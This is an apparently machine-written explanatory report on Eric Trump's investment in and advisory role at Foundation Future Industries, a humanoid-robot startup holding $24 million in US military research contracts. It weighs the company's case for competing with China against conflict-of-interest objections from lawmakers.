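# Eric Trump as chief strategy advisor to the Pentagon contractor Foundation Future Industries

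## Eric Trump, Foundation Future Industries and the advisor's role

Eric Trump, a son of US President Donald Trump, is an investor in Foundation Future Industries and its chief strategy advisor. Foundation is a San Francisco startup that builds humanoid robots meant to work in places and with tools made for people. It wants to sell them to industry and the armed forces. It has research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force that it says are worth a combined $24 million. That is a small sum by Pentagon standards, but the contracts have drawn a lot of attention because Eric Trump's father is commander-in-chief of all three services.

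### The people and the robot

Eric Trump is executive vice president of the Trump Organization, the family's property business, and holds no government post. He had been a senior adviser to his father's campaigns. According to The Daily Beast's *Eric Trump Says His Dad Donald Couldn’t Be President Without Him*, he told a podcast that he gave up that role to return to the family business, and that he rang his father after an election victory to say so. Robotics is one of several interests outside property. The Trump Organization biography of him lists two cryptocurrency ventures, World Liberty Financial and American Bitcoin, and at American Bitcoin he is co-founder and chief strategy officer. Aishwarya Jain of Reuters adds that he and his brother Donald Trump Jr. have backed the Israeli drone maker XTEND and two other companies, Unusual Machines and Powerus. (The Eric Trump Foundation, a charity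 he set up at 21, has nothing to do with the robot company.)

The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* describes the backgrounds of Foundation's three founders. Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, previously ran Synapse, which connected financial apps to banks and filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, the month Foundation began. Mike LeBlanc spent 14 years in the Marine Corps and co-founded Cobalt Robotics. He was Foundation's president until Pathak dismissed him in November 2026. Arjun Sethi heads Tribe Capital, the venture capital firm that led Foundation's first funding round. He has also left Foundation, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026).

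The first version of their robot, the Phantom MK-1, is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 176 pounds and can carry 44 pounds. It sees through eight cameras, and a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) turns an instruction into a sequence of movements while a human operator supervises or steers it remotely. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) notes that the robot lacks waterproofing and the battery life for long deployments. Pathak told Reuters that industrial customers lease a robot for about $100,000 a year and that the government pays $300,000 a unit for the defence models. In an article carried by Hiru News, he says the trials with the US military cover handling weapons but not firing them. The successor, the MK-2, was due in April 2026 and came out in November. According to a Foundation Future Industries release, it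 is 6 feet tall, weighs about 195 pounds and can carry a sustained load of 200 pounds.

### The investment and the title

TIME magazine made Eric Trump's connection to Foundation public in March 2026, in Campbell's *March of the Machines* (2026). Campbell had visited the company's headquarters in late February and watched a Phantom hold a revolver, a shotgun and a replica rifle. Well into the story, Campbell discloses that Eric Trump is an investor and "newly appointed chief strategic adviser". The Independent (Uganda) reprints the story as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). A summary of Lee's Business Insider story, *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, also dates the appointment to March.

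The date of the investment is vaguer. Foundation told Reuters in July that he had been an investor "since early this year". The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* relays a spokesperson's statement to CNBC in May that he was an investor before he became an advisor. If both statements are true, he invested in January at the earliest, and TIME's issue is dated 23 March, so he invested less than twelve weeks before becoming an advisor, and perhaps only a few days before. The company is the only source for this sequence, which does not show whether he and Pathak had already agreed on the advisory role when he invested.

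It is clearer that Eric Trump did not turn Foundation towards the military. Assembly Magazine (2025) described the company on 17 December as a startup building humanoids for the US armed forces that could carry lethal weapons. By then Pathak was publicly arguing that robots should be armed.

The size of Eric Trump's stake and the price he paid for it are not public, nor is whether he receives a salary, fees, shares or options for the advisory work. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, calls him a "key investor" but gives no figure.

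Faisal, citing CNBC, reports that Pathak owns most of the shares, so Eric Trump's stake is a minority one. The company says its largest investor is Dmitriy Chebotarev of the investment firm Vosht Capital. The Next Web estimated in spring 2026 that Foundation had raised roughly $21 million in total, including $11 million in the 2024 round. If that estimate is right and includes Eric Trump's purchase, and if he bought new shares from the company, he paid at most about $10 million, and possibly much less. Pathak has been seeking money at a valuation of $3 billion, at which each one per cent of Foundation would be worth $30 million.

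More is known about his advisory post at Space-Eyes, a defence software company in Miami, which he took in May. The company gave him a 6% stake in exchange for introductions to his contacts, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites a securities filing described by The Wall Street Journal. The terms became public because Space-Eyes was preparing to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange through a merger. Foundation's shares do not trade publicly, and no comparable document about his position there has appeared. Foundation may have agreed to different terms, but those terms matter because the Space-Eyes case shows that a company can pay him in equity for access to people he knows.

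His duties are equally unclear. The Business Insider summary says he helps with "strategic direction", which adds little to the title. Foundation's spokesperson told CNBC that he and the company share the aim of bringing manufacturing back to the United States, but that doesn't explain what he does. In his remarks to TIME, Reuters and Fox Business, Pathak discusses the robots, the factories and China, but not what Eric Trump contributes. Foundation has not disclosed how much time the role takes, how long it lasts, or whether he speaks to the officials who buy equipment for the armed forces. The last omission is the most important for anyone worried about a conflict of interest.

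Eric Trump's publicly visible work for Foundation is publicity. He appeared beside Pathak on Fox Business in April to promote the contracts, and he made a similar case to Fox News when the company was proposing its robots for patrols on the Mexican border.

Eric Trump does not appear to have a formal say in running the company. An advisor's title, unlike a director's, does not carry a vote, and until December 2026 Pathak was the only member of the board. If Pathak was sole director in early 2026, as he had been the previous August, no other director could approve or question the terms on which a president's son joined.

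On 7 December 2026 Foundation announced two new directors and a group of special advisors. They include Brian Hibbeln, who spent more than three decades in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and will advise on defence strategy. The announcement does not mention Eric Trump, but it covered only additions, so the omission does not suggest that he has left. Faisal still used both titles for him a day earlier.

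### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

- April 2024: Pathak, LeBlanc and Sethi founded the company, which PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?* was calling Foundation Robotics Labs two months later.
- June 2024: CNBC reported that Foundation had courted investors with claims of support from General Motors, which the carmaker denied.
- August 2024: Pathak announced that he had raised $11 million, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*.
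- During 2024: Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics and, with it, some military research contracts.
- August 2025: Pathak authorised a $4.6 million company loan to himself to buy a house, according to court documents cited in Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).
- Early 2026: Eric Trump invested, by the company's account.
- February 2026: Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine for trials in logistics and reconnaissance.
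- March 2026: TIME revealed that Eric Trump was an investor and the new chief strategy advisor.
- April 2026: Eric Trump and Pathak promoted the $24 million on Fox Business, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the contracts.
- May 2026: A Foundation spokesperson told CNBC that he had invested before he became an advisor.
- 23 July 2026: Foundation announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, whose processors it would use in the MK-2.
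- August 2026: Staff waited about two days for their pay until an existing investor provided a loan, according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026), which dates Pathak's own loan to 2024.
- August 2026: The Department of Homeland Security said it had no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation, as eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) reported.
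- 30 October 2026: Foundation missed its payroll.
- November 2026: Foundation launched the Phantom MK-2.
- 20 November 2026: Foundation told staff that their health cover had ended, with effect back to October, according to Faisal (2026), in *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits*.
- 25 November 2026: Pathak dismissed LeBlanc, for cause according to the company and in retaliation according to LeBlanc.
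- 2 December 2026: LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles, alleging wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages.
- 7 December 2026: Foundation announced its new directors and special advisors.

### Three views of the arrangement

Eric Trump himself gave the pressure to surpass China as his reason for investing in Foundation. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reports that he said in the April interview, "We have to win this race." On this view, Foundation is doing work the country needs, and it doesn't matter that one of its investors is a Trump.

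Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". Her phrase reflects a more general objection to conflicts of interest, situations in which a private interest could sway an official decision, whether or not it does. The officials who decide on Foundation's contracts serve under the president and know that his son stands to gain. Critics can object to this without showing that anyone intervened, because circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to doubt an official's impartiality already harm public trust.

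Defenders say Eric Trump is a private citizen who holds no office, invested in the company before becoming its chief strategy advisor, and broke no rule by doing either.

Part of this disagreement is about values and can't be settled by evidence, but much of it depends on facts. One question is where the $24 million came from and when. Foundation bought Boardwalk well over a year before Eric Trump invested, so he cannot have secured the awards Boardwalk already held, but the timing does not rule out a role in later or future awards. Another question is whether humanoid robots would be useful in war. If tracked vehicles and drones do the same jobs better and more cheaply, competition with China may be a reason to buy robots, but not Foundation's. A third is what Eric Trump's name has brought the company in money, customers or official goodwill, given that by December 2026 it was missing payrolls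 and facing a lawsuit from one of its founders.

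## The case for the company: a robotics race with China

Eric Trump made his main public argument for Foundation on 23 April 2026, when he and Pathak appeared on *Mornings with Maria*, Maria Bartiromo's Fox Business programme. Fox Business presented the $24 million as a newly won Pentagon contract for robots that could breach enemy sites and spare American lives, although TIME had reported the same total a month earlier. Fox titled the posted clip *US ramps up humanoid robotics as China threat grows in AI race*. Fox Business illustrated its report with a picture of a humanoid robot crossing the finish line of a half-marathon held in Beijing four days before the broadcast.

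### What the two men said

Bartiromo asked Eric Trump how he got involved with the company and what attracted him to it. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports that he wanted to help the United States beat China to battle-ready robots. He says he helped the country win in cryptocurrency in the same way, by investing early. "We better be winning this race in the United States of America," he said. He had seen the robots in action and thought they could reshape military operations. He also said that they follow commands, and that they fist-bump and high-five the people they meet.

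He expected the robots to change industry, the military and hospitality, and called their uses "unlimited". Pathak also mentioned construction and disaster relief. The range of uses appeals to investors because factories and hotels could buy far more robots than armies do. But the Pentagon has no reason to pay for hotel robots, so the case for its contracts has to rest on defence.

Pathak made most of that argument. He said China was making progress with autonomous machines on land and in the air. In his view, the United States was still competitive in the air, and the contract would help strengthen it on land. "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it," he told Bartiromo. He also predicted that the Phantom 2, which had not yet been unveiled, would be stronger than any other humanoid robot in the world, including China's.

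The distinction between air and land explains why a country with so many military aircraft and drones should want ground robots too, but not why those robots should walk. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that resembled a small tank, according to the TIME story reprinted by The Independent (Uganda).

Eric Trump's other known remarks on robotics add little. Wilkins quotes him as telling Fox, "We have to win robotics in the United States of America," and places the remark in an April interview about patrols on the Mexican border. However, the Fox News article on the border plan dates from 16 August. A reprint of that article, *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (Picasso, 2026), quotes Pathak and a Department of Homeland Security spokesperson but not Eric Trump. He may instead have made the remark on Fox Business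 in April, so it is not good evidence that he argued for the border plan.

Pathak's case for that plan does not mention China. He told Picasso that people still patrol the border because drones and watchtowers can't do everything, and that humanoids could take on some of that work on rough ground and perhaps in tunnels. He said they could keep watch around the clock while officers stayed somewhere safe. He was willing to arm the robots if the government asked, though for the near future he wanted a human to decide what to do about anyone they detected.

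### The argument step by step

Neither man set the China argument out in full on Fox Business, and LeBlanc supplied some of the reasoning elsewhere. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. China is building humanoid robots that it could use in war.
2. Such robots will matter in fighting on land.
3. The United States will fall behind in them unless its government funds their development.
4. Foundation can supply them.
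5. Therefore, funding Foundation serves the country.

eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that China accounted for about 90% of the 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. The Chinese maker Unitree hoped to ship up to 20,000 in 2026. These figures cover humanoids in general, whereas Eric Trump was talking about robots for battle. People usually link the two by arguing that the technology is dual-use, since a robot that can carry a box through a warehouse might one day carry ammunition through a trench. Pathak told TIME that an arms race in humanoid soldiers was "already happening", but a Chinese developer was more cautious in CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away* (2026).

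The two men said least about why the government has to pay. By one estimate, private investors had already put in almost as much as the contracts are worth, and Pathak expects industrial customers to buy the same robot. Washington can also help American manufacturers without giving them contracts. In July it banned foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. A defender of public funding could reasonably answer that military work needs a military customer, because no factory will pay for a robot to learn to breach doors under fire. But that argument supports a narrower programme than "winning robotics".

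Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026) reported that Foundation had deployed around ten humanoids by September 2026. The company told TIME that it eventually aimed to build 30,000 a year, and Pathak thought each robot would probably cost less than $20,000 once production reached half a million. Research contracts don't require production at that scale, but if the United States is racing a country that ships humanoids by the thousand, Foundation's ability to manufacture them matters as much as its ability to design them.

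### Robots instead of soldiers

LeBlanc made the most developed case for robot soldiers before Pathak dismissed him in November. *From combat to space* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that he had been a major in the Marine Corps and had taken part in more than 300 combat missions. He told Campbell there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

LeBlanc argues first that robots could fight in place of young recruits. A robot's destruction doesn't leave a grieving family or cause the political backlash that follows military deaths. Robots do not tire or panic, so in his view they would show more restraint than frightened soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes under stress. They could also work among radiation, chemicals or biological agents that would kill a person.

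Entering a building is the clearest example. CBN News' *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* (2026) lists clearing buildings among the most dangerous moments in war. When TIME visited in February, Foundation was due to begin tests with the Marine Corps course on methods of entry, in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors. Whoever places the charge has to stand in front of the door without knowing who is behind it. If a robot does this, the worst likely result is the loss of an expensive machine. In NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*, Pathak makes a similar argument about ground warfare generally, calling the robots a "first line of defense" that would reduce human casualties.

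This is a strong argument for sending a machine, but it would apply equally to a tracked robot with an arm. LeBlanc's argument for a human shape is about equipment. The US military already owns vast numbers of heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees designed for human hands and bodies. Other robots need specially made weapons and tools, whereas a humanoid could in principle use what the military already has. LeBlanc said that "having a humanoid really unlocks the entire U.S. military." This advantage depends on the robot using that equipment about as well as a soldier can, which is much harder to achieve than a human shape.

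LeBlanc also drew on his trip to Ukraine with the robots. Troops there shelter in fortified positions, and drones can attack them whenever they come out. He thought humanoids could bring them supplies and scout ahead, including in low bunkers that drones can't enter. The robots' heat signature resembles a person's, so they might also confuse enemy surveillance.

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities, gave TIME a reason to doubt that robots would save lives overall: "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." If she is right, robots could save soldiers in each battle and still lead governments to fight more battles. LeBlanc expects the opposite. He believes that huge robot armies would cancel out each side's advantage, much as nuclear weapons do, and that a war between machines would become "an economic conflict". Nobody has been able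 to test this prediction. Civilians would still be affected, since LeBlanc accepts that the warring sides would try to break each other's morale, for instance by attacking energy supplies. He argues only that this is better than firebombing a population.

LeBlanc's second moral argument does depend on China. eWeek reports that he told NBC Bay Area the robots were like a shotgun, terrifying in a criminal's hands and possibly "a godsend" in a sheriff's, and that there was "no moral debate going on in China" about using robots in combat. David DeCosse, who has studied the ethics of war at Santa Clara University, replied that Americans should not want to join "a race to the bottom". He also feared that people would feel less responsible for killing if a robot did it. LeBlanc offered no evidence about what Chinese officials debate. Even if he is right, their lack of scruples would show that American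 restraint might put the United States at a disadvantage, not that it would be wrong.

### Winning the race or keeping it going

Eric Trump wants the United States to win the race, but Pathak's position is less clear. "World war is bad," he told TIME in March, but "a cold war is genuinely a good thing", because it makes everyone innovate quickly. He also said, "We want China to have humanoid robots," and that he wanted America and everybody else to have them too. The following month he sat beside Eric Trump on a programme about the Chinese threat and promised a robot stronger than any of China's.

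The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can welcome a strong competitor and still try to beat it, but they suggest different policies. If the aim is to win, Washington should try to slow Chinese progress as well as pay for American robots. Pathak's remark to TIME implies that Chinese progress is useful because it pushes American engineers to work faster. A rivalry that never ends would also benefit a company selling to one of the rivals, whichever is ahead.

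LeBlanc used both ideas. He said humanoid soldiers would be part of America's next conflict and that the country could not spend decades developing them, because its adversaries would not take that long. That is an argument for getting ahead quickly. But his comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on both sides having robot armies of roughly equal strength. If the United States won the race decisively, the balance he expected to keep the peace would not exist.

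### What the argument leaves out

If China is building robot soldiers that will matter on land, and the United States needs public money to keep up, the government would have good reason to fund humanoid robots. Foundation's ability to supply them would not make it the best company to fund. Tesla and Figure AI also build humanoids in the United States, and The Star's *America wants to make its own humanoid robots. That won't be easy* (2026) describes a new generation of American startups trying to compete with China. The money could also go to other kinds of military robot. TIME reported in March that Scout AI, which adds AI to existing vehicles and drones, was negotiating $225 million in Pentagon contracts.

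LeBlanc's answer to this, in an interview with NBC Bay Area, was that other firms' refusals to arm robots had given Foundation "a clear path". Six robotics firms led by Boston Dynamics had signed an open letter in 2022 pledging not to weaponise their machines. His point is the best argument for Foundation in particular, since a supplier that is willing to arm its robots is more useful to an army than a better one that isn't. It is a weaker defence of the existing contracts, which cover logistics, inspection and weapons handling, according to eWeek. A company that pledged never to arm a robot could still build one that carries supplies or inspects equipment. It is also unclear how many competitors would refuse military work. Tesla did not answer TIME's questions about whether it was preparing its Optimus robot for military use.

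The argument does even less to explain why Foundation needs Eric Trump. The reasons he gave Bartiromo for investing don't show what he contributes. China's progress would be just as good a reason for anyone else to invest, and the Phantom would be neither stronger nor cheaper to build with a different chief strategy advisor. His comparison with cryptocurrency doesn't explain his role either, because an early investor may speed a new market's growth, but so would another investor with the same amount of money. Foundation's contracts come from a government that his father leads, which is what critics of the interview objected to.

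Eric Trump got, or at least helped get, Foundation a hearing on national television. A defender could say that a famous backer draws money and attention to a technology the country has neglected. That is an argument for publicity, and it would apply equally if China had no robots.

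## The objection: a president's son and contracts from his father's government

Senator Elizabeth Warren responded to the Fox Business interview on social media, sharing a post in which the journalist Aaron Rupar said Eric Trump was "bragging" about the contract. Benzinga's *Elizabeth Warren Sounds Alarm On Eric Trump-Linked Company Getting Pentagon Deal* quotes her as writing that Eric Trump had gone on Fox to boast of "ANOTHER multimillion-dollar contract from the Trump administration", and asking whether the Pentagon was now "just a cash machine for Trump's kids". Her full sentence, "This looks like corruption in plain sight", was slightly more cautious than the phrase most outlets quoted from it.

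Her post treats Foundation's combined $24 million as a single contract Eric Trump had just won. She called it "another" because she had been asking about a series of deals since January, when she and two other Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about companies linked to Donald Trump Jr. The Pentagon's reply did not satisfy them. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Following New Pentagon Response, Warren and Blumenthal Press Hegseth* (2026) concluded that the department had no protections against the risk from the family's investments.

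Other critics were harsher. Common Dreams quotes Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, who thought the interview showed that the US government was among the most corrupt on earth. One television interview is weak evidence for that. The political scientist Donald Moynihan suggested that higher military and immigration spending was partly meant to create a "slush fund" for the president's family, friends and donors, but $24 million in contracts is weak evidence of the motive for a defence budget. Ron Filipkowski, editor-in-chief of the news site MeidasTouch, objected that Eric Trump had never worked in this industry before his father became president. If he knows little about robots or weapons, his name is an obvious explanation for his value to Foundation. But he also brought money, and plenty of investors know little about the products they back.

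### The requests to the inspector general

Representative Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, raised the matter with the Pentagon's independent watchdog, Inspector General Platte B. Moring III, on 8 May. Garcia (2026) asked whether existing safeguards could stop political appointees from steering contracts to companies in which the president's family has a financial interest. He listed 12 such companies, including Foundation, and asked whether the Pentagon had followed its own rules with each.

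Garcia noted that Eric Trump had described himself on the programme as "coming from hospitality". He also described Foundation as Eric Trump's employer, although an advisor isn't necessarily an employee. Citing Fox Business, he wrote that the administration had "just" awarded the $24 million, and he counted Foundation among the companies that won contracts after a Trump became involved, but an interview in April can't establish that the award came after Eric Trump joined. Garcia's better example was Powerus, a drone maker that named both brothers as investors in March and announced its first Pentagon contract on 30 April.

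On 13 July The Washington Post reported that 15 companies with investment from the sons' funds had received $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans. The next day senators questioned Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, about the figure at his confirmation hearing, according to Raw Story's *Trump's Pentagon comptroller confronted over billions awarded to the president's sons* (2026). That headline is imprecise, because the money went to companies in which the sons' funds hold stakes. Warren, Garcia and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth then made a joint request in a letter to Moring on 4 August. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) dates this letter to May, apparently through a mix-up with Garcia's letter.

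The letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), does name Foundation, in a two-sentence entry that is ninth among 14 matters of particular concern. Five of the 14 concern Pentagon officials with their own business ties and don't involve the Trump family. Foundation's is the only entry that names Eric Trump. Oddly, it leaves out his position as chief strategy advisor and describes the company as backed by American Ventures, an investment firm in which both brothers are investors. It also dates the $24 million to April 2026, the month of the interview.

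The four lawmakers asked Moring to identify every Pentagon award since January 2025 that involved a company affiliated with the Trump family, review how officials made those decisions, and examine whether anyone had passed non-public information to investors. They also asked him to assess two proposals then before Congress: a code of conduct for the Pentagon's investment arms, and a ban on its Office of Strategic Capital buying shares in companies where the president's family holds a stake. Neither proposal would affect Foundation much, since it has research contracts with the armed services and no reported investment from that office.

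No public answer from Moring to the August letter had appeared by early December. His record gave its signatories little reason to expect an inquiry. Their letter lists four earlier requests that his office had turned down, including requests about conflicts of interest in immigration contracting and the Qatari jet that the Pentagon accepted for the president's use. In April he also declined to investigate an Army helicopter flight near the musician Kid Rock's home. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights* (2026), Moring explained that Hegseth had decided not to pursue the matter and said he would not investigate that decision.

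Still, Moring has not always protected the administration. *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith, 2026) cites a September report on the Iran war that he issued with two other inspectors general. The report disclosed information that the administration had withheld from the public and that contradicted its account of the war. Moring's silence about the sons' companies may reflect deference to Trump, who appointed him, a slow review, or a view that the request was too broad.

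The lawmakers may soon depend on him less, because Garcia is expected to chair the Oversight Committee in the next Congress and could then seek subpoenas with a majority behind him, which he lacked in 2026. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026) reports that he sent the letters in November, ahead of investigations that will cover the family's business dealings. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) describes them as demands to keep records. The national security lawyer Bradley Moss had given Eric Trump the same advice on the day of the interview.

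Republicans have mostly stayed out of the dispute, though by October one Republican senator wanted the Judiciary Committee to subpoena Donald Trump Jr. along with Hunter Biden, according to ABC News.

### Why officials would not need an instruction

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, says that officials "will feel pressure to use contract awards to enrich the president's family." She was speaking about Powerus in *Drone Maker Partly Owned by Trump Sons Bids for Pentagon Contracts*, but her reasoning applies at least as well to Foundation, where Eric Trump is both an investor and the chief strategy advisor.

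An official deciding whether to continue a research contract with Foundation would know from television that Eric Trump is the company's chief strategy advisor. Ending the contract might annoy somebody senior, while extending it would cost a few million dollars that few people outside the programme would notice. The official could feel this pressure even if nobody called and Eric Trump didn't know the decision was pending. An expert quoted in The Washington Post, and then in the August letter, thought it would be "completely reasonable" for a federal decision-maker to see acting against the family's financial interests as dangerous.

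This pressure would also affect decisions made after a contract is awarded, when officials judge test results, approve further phases of work and decide what to do if a contractor gets into difficulty. Foundation missed a payroll in October, so officials may now have to consider whether it can complete its work. Even if every contract predated Eric Trump's investment, the officials who supervise them have known about his involvement since March.

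A second worry is that competitors who expect the firm advised by the president's son to win may not spend money on a bid, leaving the armed forces to choose from a weaker field. Some evidence from another part of the Pentagon suggests that executives are thinking about political connections. Brodie Sutherland, who runs a tungsten mining company seeking Pentagon money, told ProPublica that he hoped firms didn't "need to be chums with Trump Jr." to get a project approved. His company had hired a lobbyist, which suggests that some rivals respond by seeking connections of their own, and this also wastes money. Nobody has reported that a maker of humanoid robots stayed out of a competition because of Foundation.

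Outsiders can't easily find out whether any of this has happened. Eric Trump's stake and pay are still secret, and the Pentagon's checks don't cover him. Garcia quotes the Pentagon telling senators that it manages conflicts through the "diligent collection and review of financial disclosure forms for employees". Those forms would show whether a contracting officer owned shares in Foundation, but not whether the president's son did, because he holds no office and doesn't have to file one.

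A weakness of the objection is that it is hard to disprove. If officials can favour Foundation without being told to, the absence of an instruction does not rule out favouritism, and a critic could make the same complaint about any contract the company wins. It would help to know whether officials gave Foundation more money, or asked less of it, than they did with similar small firms at the same stage. Refusals are also evidence. By August, Foundation's border plan had not won it a pilot or prime contract from the Department of Homeland Security, so Eric Trump's involvement does not always lead to a sale.

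### Influence and appearance

"Corruption" can refer to several things here, each requiring different evidence. Proving influence would require a document or witness showing that someone used the family connection to obtain a contract, or that an official awarded one because of it. *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), a Washington Post follow-up carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that no evidence has surfaced of either brother inappropriately using political connections to advocate for his companies. It adds that such advocacy would not be illegal. Both brothers deny having any part in government contracts.

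Influence could be likely, though unproven, if an award were unusually large or fast, or if officials overruled the specialists who assessed it. The overall funding of the companies the sons have invested in is suggestive. Leaving out SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril, these companies have gained more than three times as much in government contracts and other funding as they had before the president's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the Pentagon was moving money towards small, new defence firms anyway, with support from both parties, and investors try to pick companies that are about to grow. The quantum computing firm PsiQuantum, for example, had been working with the Air Force since 2022 and won another contract five months before Donald Trump Jr.'s venture firm invested. The increase would look more suspicious if comparable companies without ties to the Trumps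 had not grown as well, but the published totals don't include that comparison or show Foundation separately.

An appearance of a conflict requires much less, only reasonable doubt about officials' impartiality, and Foundation's case clearly meets that standard. The president's son owns part of a contractor, advises it on strategy and went on national television to promote the contracts it had received from his father's armed services. Garcia's press release, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands DOD Watchdog Investigate* (House Oversight Democrats, 2026), refers to "the appearance of possible corruption", which is milder than the accusations in his letter and easier to support.

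The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* takes a similar view. It describes the contracting route as legally routine and argues that the real controversy is whether a president's son should promote defence work that his father's administration pays for. On this view, the interview caused much of the damage. If Eric Trump had held the same shares and said nothing, the conflict of interest would have been just as real, but far fewer people would have known about it, including the officials who might feel pressured by it.

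### Foundation beside the sons' other companies

Most of the money in the published totals went to companies tied to Donald Trump Jr. He is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture firm he joined days after his father's re-election in November 2024. He shares in its profits but does not sit on the committee that chooses its investments. Eric Trump invests in defence technology through American Ventures, the venture arm of Dominari Holdings, an investment bank with offices in Trump Tower. He may therefore own his stake in Foundation through that fund, although neither he nor the company has explained the arrangement.

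The table compares Foundation with the main companies the lawmakers named. The amounts come from their August letter, with two exceptions. ABC News took Anduril's from federal contract records and the president's October announcement, and the Powerus entry comes from Garcia.

| Company | Link to the brothers | Reported awards |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | $2.1 billion |
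| Anduril | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | About $1.8 billion, plus $2.9 billion promised for a factory |
| Hadrian (automated factories) | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | $980 million |
| Vulcan Elements (magnets) | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | $620 million loan and $10 million in contracts |
| PsiQuantum | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | $135.8 million, including $10.8 million before the investment |
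| Cerebras (computer chips) | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | $45 million |
| Foundation | Eric, as investor and advisor; both, through American Ventures | $24 million |
| Unusual Machines (drone parts) | Donald Jr., as shareholder and advisory board member | $12.8 million |
| Firehawk (rocket engines) | Donald Jr., through 1789 Capital | $4.9 million |
| Powerus | Both, as investors | First Pentagon contract, value not stated |

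Foundation's $24 million is 0.75% of The Washington Post's $3.2 billion and at most 0.4% of the total that ABC News gave in October, which was more than $6 billion in active or promised contracts since the sons' investments. The difference between the two totals is not a reliable measure of growth. The Post's total was for July and excluded $3.1 billion in options that the government might take up later. ABC published its total the day after the president announced that the Navy would put $2.9 billion towards an Anduril plant near Baltimore, which is about the difference between the totals. Even without that plant, the individual awards in the table add up to more than $3.2 billion, so the Post must have left out part of some of them.

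The awards cited in Garcia's May letter give a better idea of Foundation's place among the startups than a comparison with SpaceX and Anduril, which are so large that almost anything looks small beside them. The awards total roughly $727 million, including the $620 million Vulcan loan. Foundation accounts for about 22% of the remaining roughly $107 million, second only to Cerebras.

Foundation also stands out for how closely a Trump is involved. Anduril was winning federal contracts in 2019, has many other investors and does not need Donald Trump Jr. to explain it to the public. Foundation is a small company that gave Eric Trump a title and put him on television beside its chief executive. An official could work with Anduril for years without thinking about 1789 Capital, but would find it harder to overlook Eric Trump's role at Foundation.

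An investor can also gain more from a contract than the contract itself is worth. At the valuation Foundation has been seeking, a 1% stake would be worth more than all its military contracts combined. Government business can help persuade investors that a young company deserves such a valuation. Estimates of Vulcan's value rose from around $200 million to around $2 billion after the Pentagon announced its loan to the company.

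### The Vulcan Elements loan

That loan is the only case in which reporters have found White House involvement. Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina company founded in 2023, makes rare-earth magnets for drones, satellites and other equipment. 1789 Capital took a stake in the company in August 2025. About three months later, the Pentagon announced a conditional loan of $620 million to Vulcan, which then had fewer than 50 employees.

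In May 2026 ProPublica reported, citing Defense Department records and anonymous officials, that the request had come from Peter Navarro, the president's senior counsellor for trade and manufacturing and a friend of Donald Trump Jr. One official said Vulcan's was the only deal, out of dozens the Pentagon was considering, that a top presidential aide had initiated. Another said staff worked late into the night to finish in weeks a process that generally takes many months. This official said, "The call came from the White House: We have to get this done."

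Richard Painter, President George W. Bush's former chief ethics lawyer, told ProPublica that presidential aides should not intervene in such decisions, particularly when the president's family stands to benefit. In their August letter, the lawmakers argue that Navarro may have broken federal ethics rules. *Lawmakers Demand Answers After the White House Initiated a $620M Loan* (Faturechi, 2026) reports that Warren and other Democrats had already demanded an explanation from Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

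There is strong evidence that the White House intervened, but much weaker evidence of why. Even in this case, nobody has shown that Donald Trump Jr. asked for money or that Navarro sought it for his benefit. Navarro had long argued that the United States depended too heavily on Chinese rare earths, which would be enough reason to want an American magnet factory. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson says he did not discuss Vulcan with Navarro and doesn't know how the deal came together. ProPublica could not establish whether Navarro's request reached the Pentagon as an order or a recommendation.

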